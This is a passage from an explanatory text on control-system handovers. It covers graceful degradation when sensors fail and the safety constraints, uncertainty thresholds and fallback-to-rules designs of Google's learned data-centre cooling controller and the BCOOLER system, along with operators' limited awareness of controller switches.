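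Bumpless transfer is still worth having, because a valve that suddenly closes by 22 points can upset the process just as the operator takes over. But it also removes a disturbance that might have attracted the operator's attention. A plant that uses bumpless transfer therefore needs another way to signal the mode change, especially when the operator did not request it. The signal should last as long as the new mode does, unlike the one-second chirps on the *Royal Majesty*.

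### Dropping to a simpler mode when a sensor fails

Engineers can set up a controller to fall back in stages when a measurement becomes unreliable. Suppose the tank has two controllers. The first reads the temperature and calculates how much steam the tank needs. The second measures the steam flow and moves the valve to deliver that amount.

| Sensors working | What the controllers do | What the operator has to do |
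|---|---|---|
| Temperature and flow | Control the temperature by adjusting the steam flow | Supervise |
| Flow only | Hold the steam flow at its last target | Control the temperature by changing that target |
| Neither | Leave the valve in its last position | Control the valve directly, using other instruments |

This is graceful degradation, and it has the drawbacks of partial disengagement. In the middle row, the flow display shows the steam exactly on target while nobody controls the temperature. An operator who sees one controller working well may assume the other is too.

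The fallback also begins only if the controller detects the bad measurement. It can easily reject a missing signal or a reading of 900°C, but a sensor stuck at 79°C is much harder to detect. The controller would measure a tank that was always one degree too cold, and would keep opening the valve while the real temperature rose. The operator would have time to notice, but could do so only if a second thermometer or some other sign showed that the tank was getting too hot.

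### Learned controllers for cooling

The controllers described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. In the past decade, companies have also tried controllers that learn from data. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to manage cooling in Google's data centres. An earlier version only made recommendations, but the operators found them too much effort to carry out, so the new version acted directly.

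Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient action that met its safety constraints. A local controller checked the instructions before carrying them out. The system automatically gave up control if it violated a constraint, and the operators could switch it off at any time. In either case, the plant fell back on conventional rules, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes.

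This differs from a car's handover because another machine takes over first. The conventional rules keep the servers cool while people work out what went wrong, so the operator doesn't have to start adjusting pumps within ten seconds. An unnecessary handover also does little harm. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30%, and falling back for an hour mainly loses that hour's savings. The designers can therefore let the system give up control as soon as a problem is suspected.

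The system also estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. The article doesn't mention showing these estimates to operators. A supporter of early warnings would want operators to see them, because a plant can be running normally while the system has fewer and fewer actions it is confident in.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, show in more detail how this can happen. They adapted the data-centre method for a university campus and for a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Their system, BCOOLER, considered up to 100,000 actions every five minutes. For each one, it predicted measurements such as water temperatures, and kept the action only if:

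predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

The uncertainty is how much several neural networks trained on the same data disagree, and α sets how cautious the system is. BCOOLER allows fewer actions as the disagreement grows. For example, if a water temperature must not exceed 7.0°C, an action would bring it to 6.6°C, and α is 1, BCOOLER would allow the action at an uncertainty of 0.3 degrees but reject it at 0.5.

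According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), BCOOLER hands control back to the building's conventional rules when it has no safe action. The number of safe actions remaining could therefore serve as an early warning, but it would need careful interpretation. Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER sometimes ran out of actions when the plant was in no danger, because some of its 59 constraints on actions and 24 on the resulting measurements contradicted each other. An operator who saw only that BCOOLER had stopped couldn't tell whether the plant was in danger or the constraints were badly written.

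Some sensors also caused trouble by jumping suddenly, sticking at one value or giving physically impossible readings. BCOOLER detected many of these faults automatically, and could fill a short gap with an earlier reading. The researchers found others only by watching its performance closely, or after a handover, when they saw that it had lost control of the plant.

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for some slightly miscalibrated sensors. This improved its performance but also masked the fault, much as a steering motor can mask a leaking tyre by correcting for it. If the conventional rules then took over, they would use the uncorrected readings, and the plant might drift away from where the operators expected it to be even if the switch were perfectly smooth.

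### Operators and the learned controller

In three-month trials, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The 2026 survey describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to their own. This distinction matters little for handovers, because operators may be unable to predict either system's choices.

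One of Google's operators, Dan Fuenffinger, said it was "amazing" to see the system use winter weather to produce unusually cold water. An operator surprised by a controller's strategy may also be surprised by what changes when it switches off. Gamble and Gao give energy figures showing that the system worked well while it was in control, and they describe the safety mechanisms meant to stop it. But they report no study of whether operators knew which controller was active, why the system had given up control, or what the plant would do next.

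The BCOOLER trials provided many chances to study handovers, because the researchers switched between the learned and conventional controllers every day. But they were comparing energy use, and each controller left the plant in a state that affected the next one's results, so they excluded the first two hours after every handover from their analysis.
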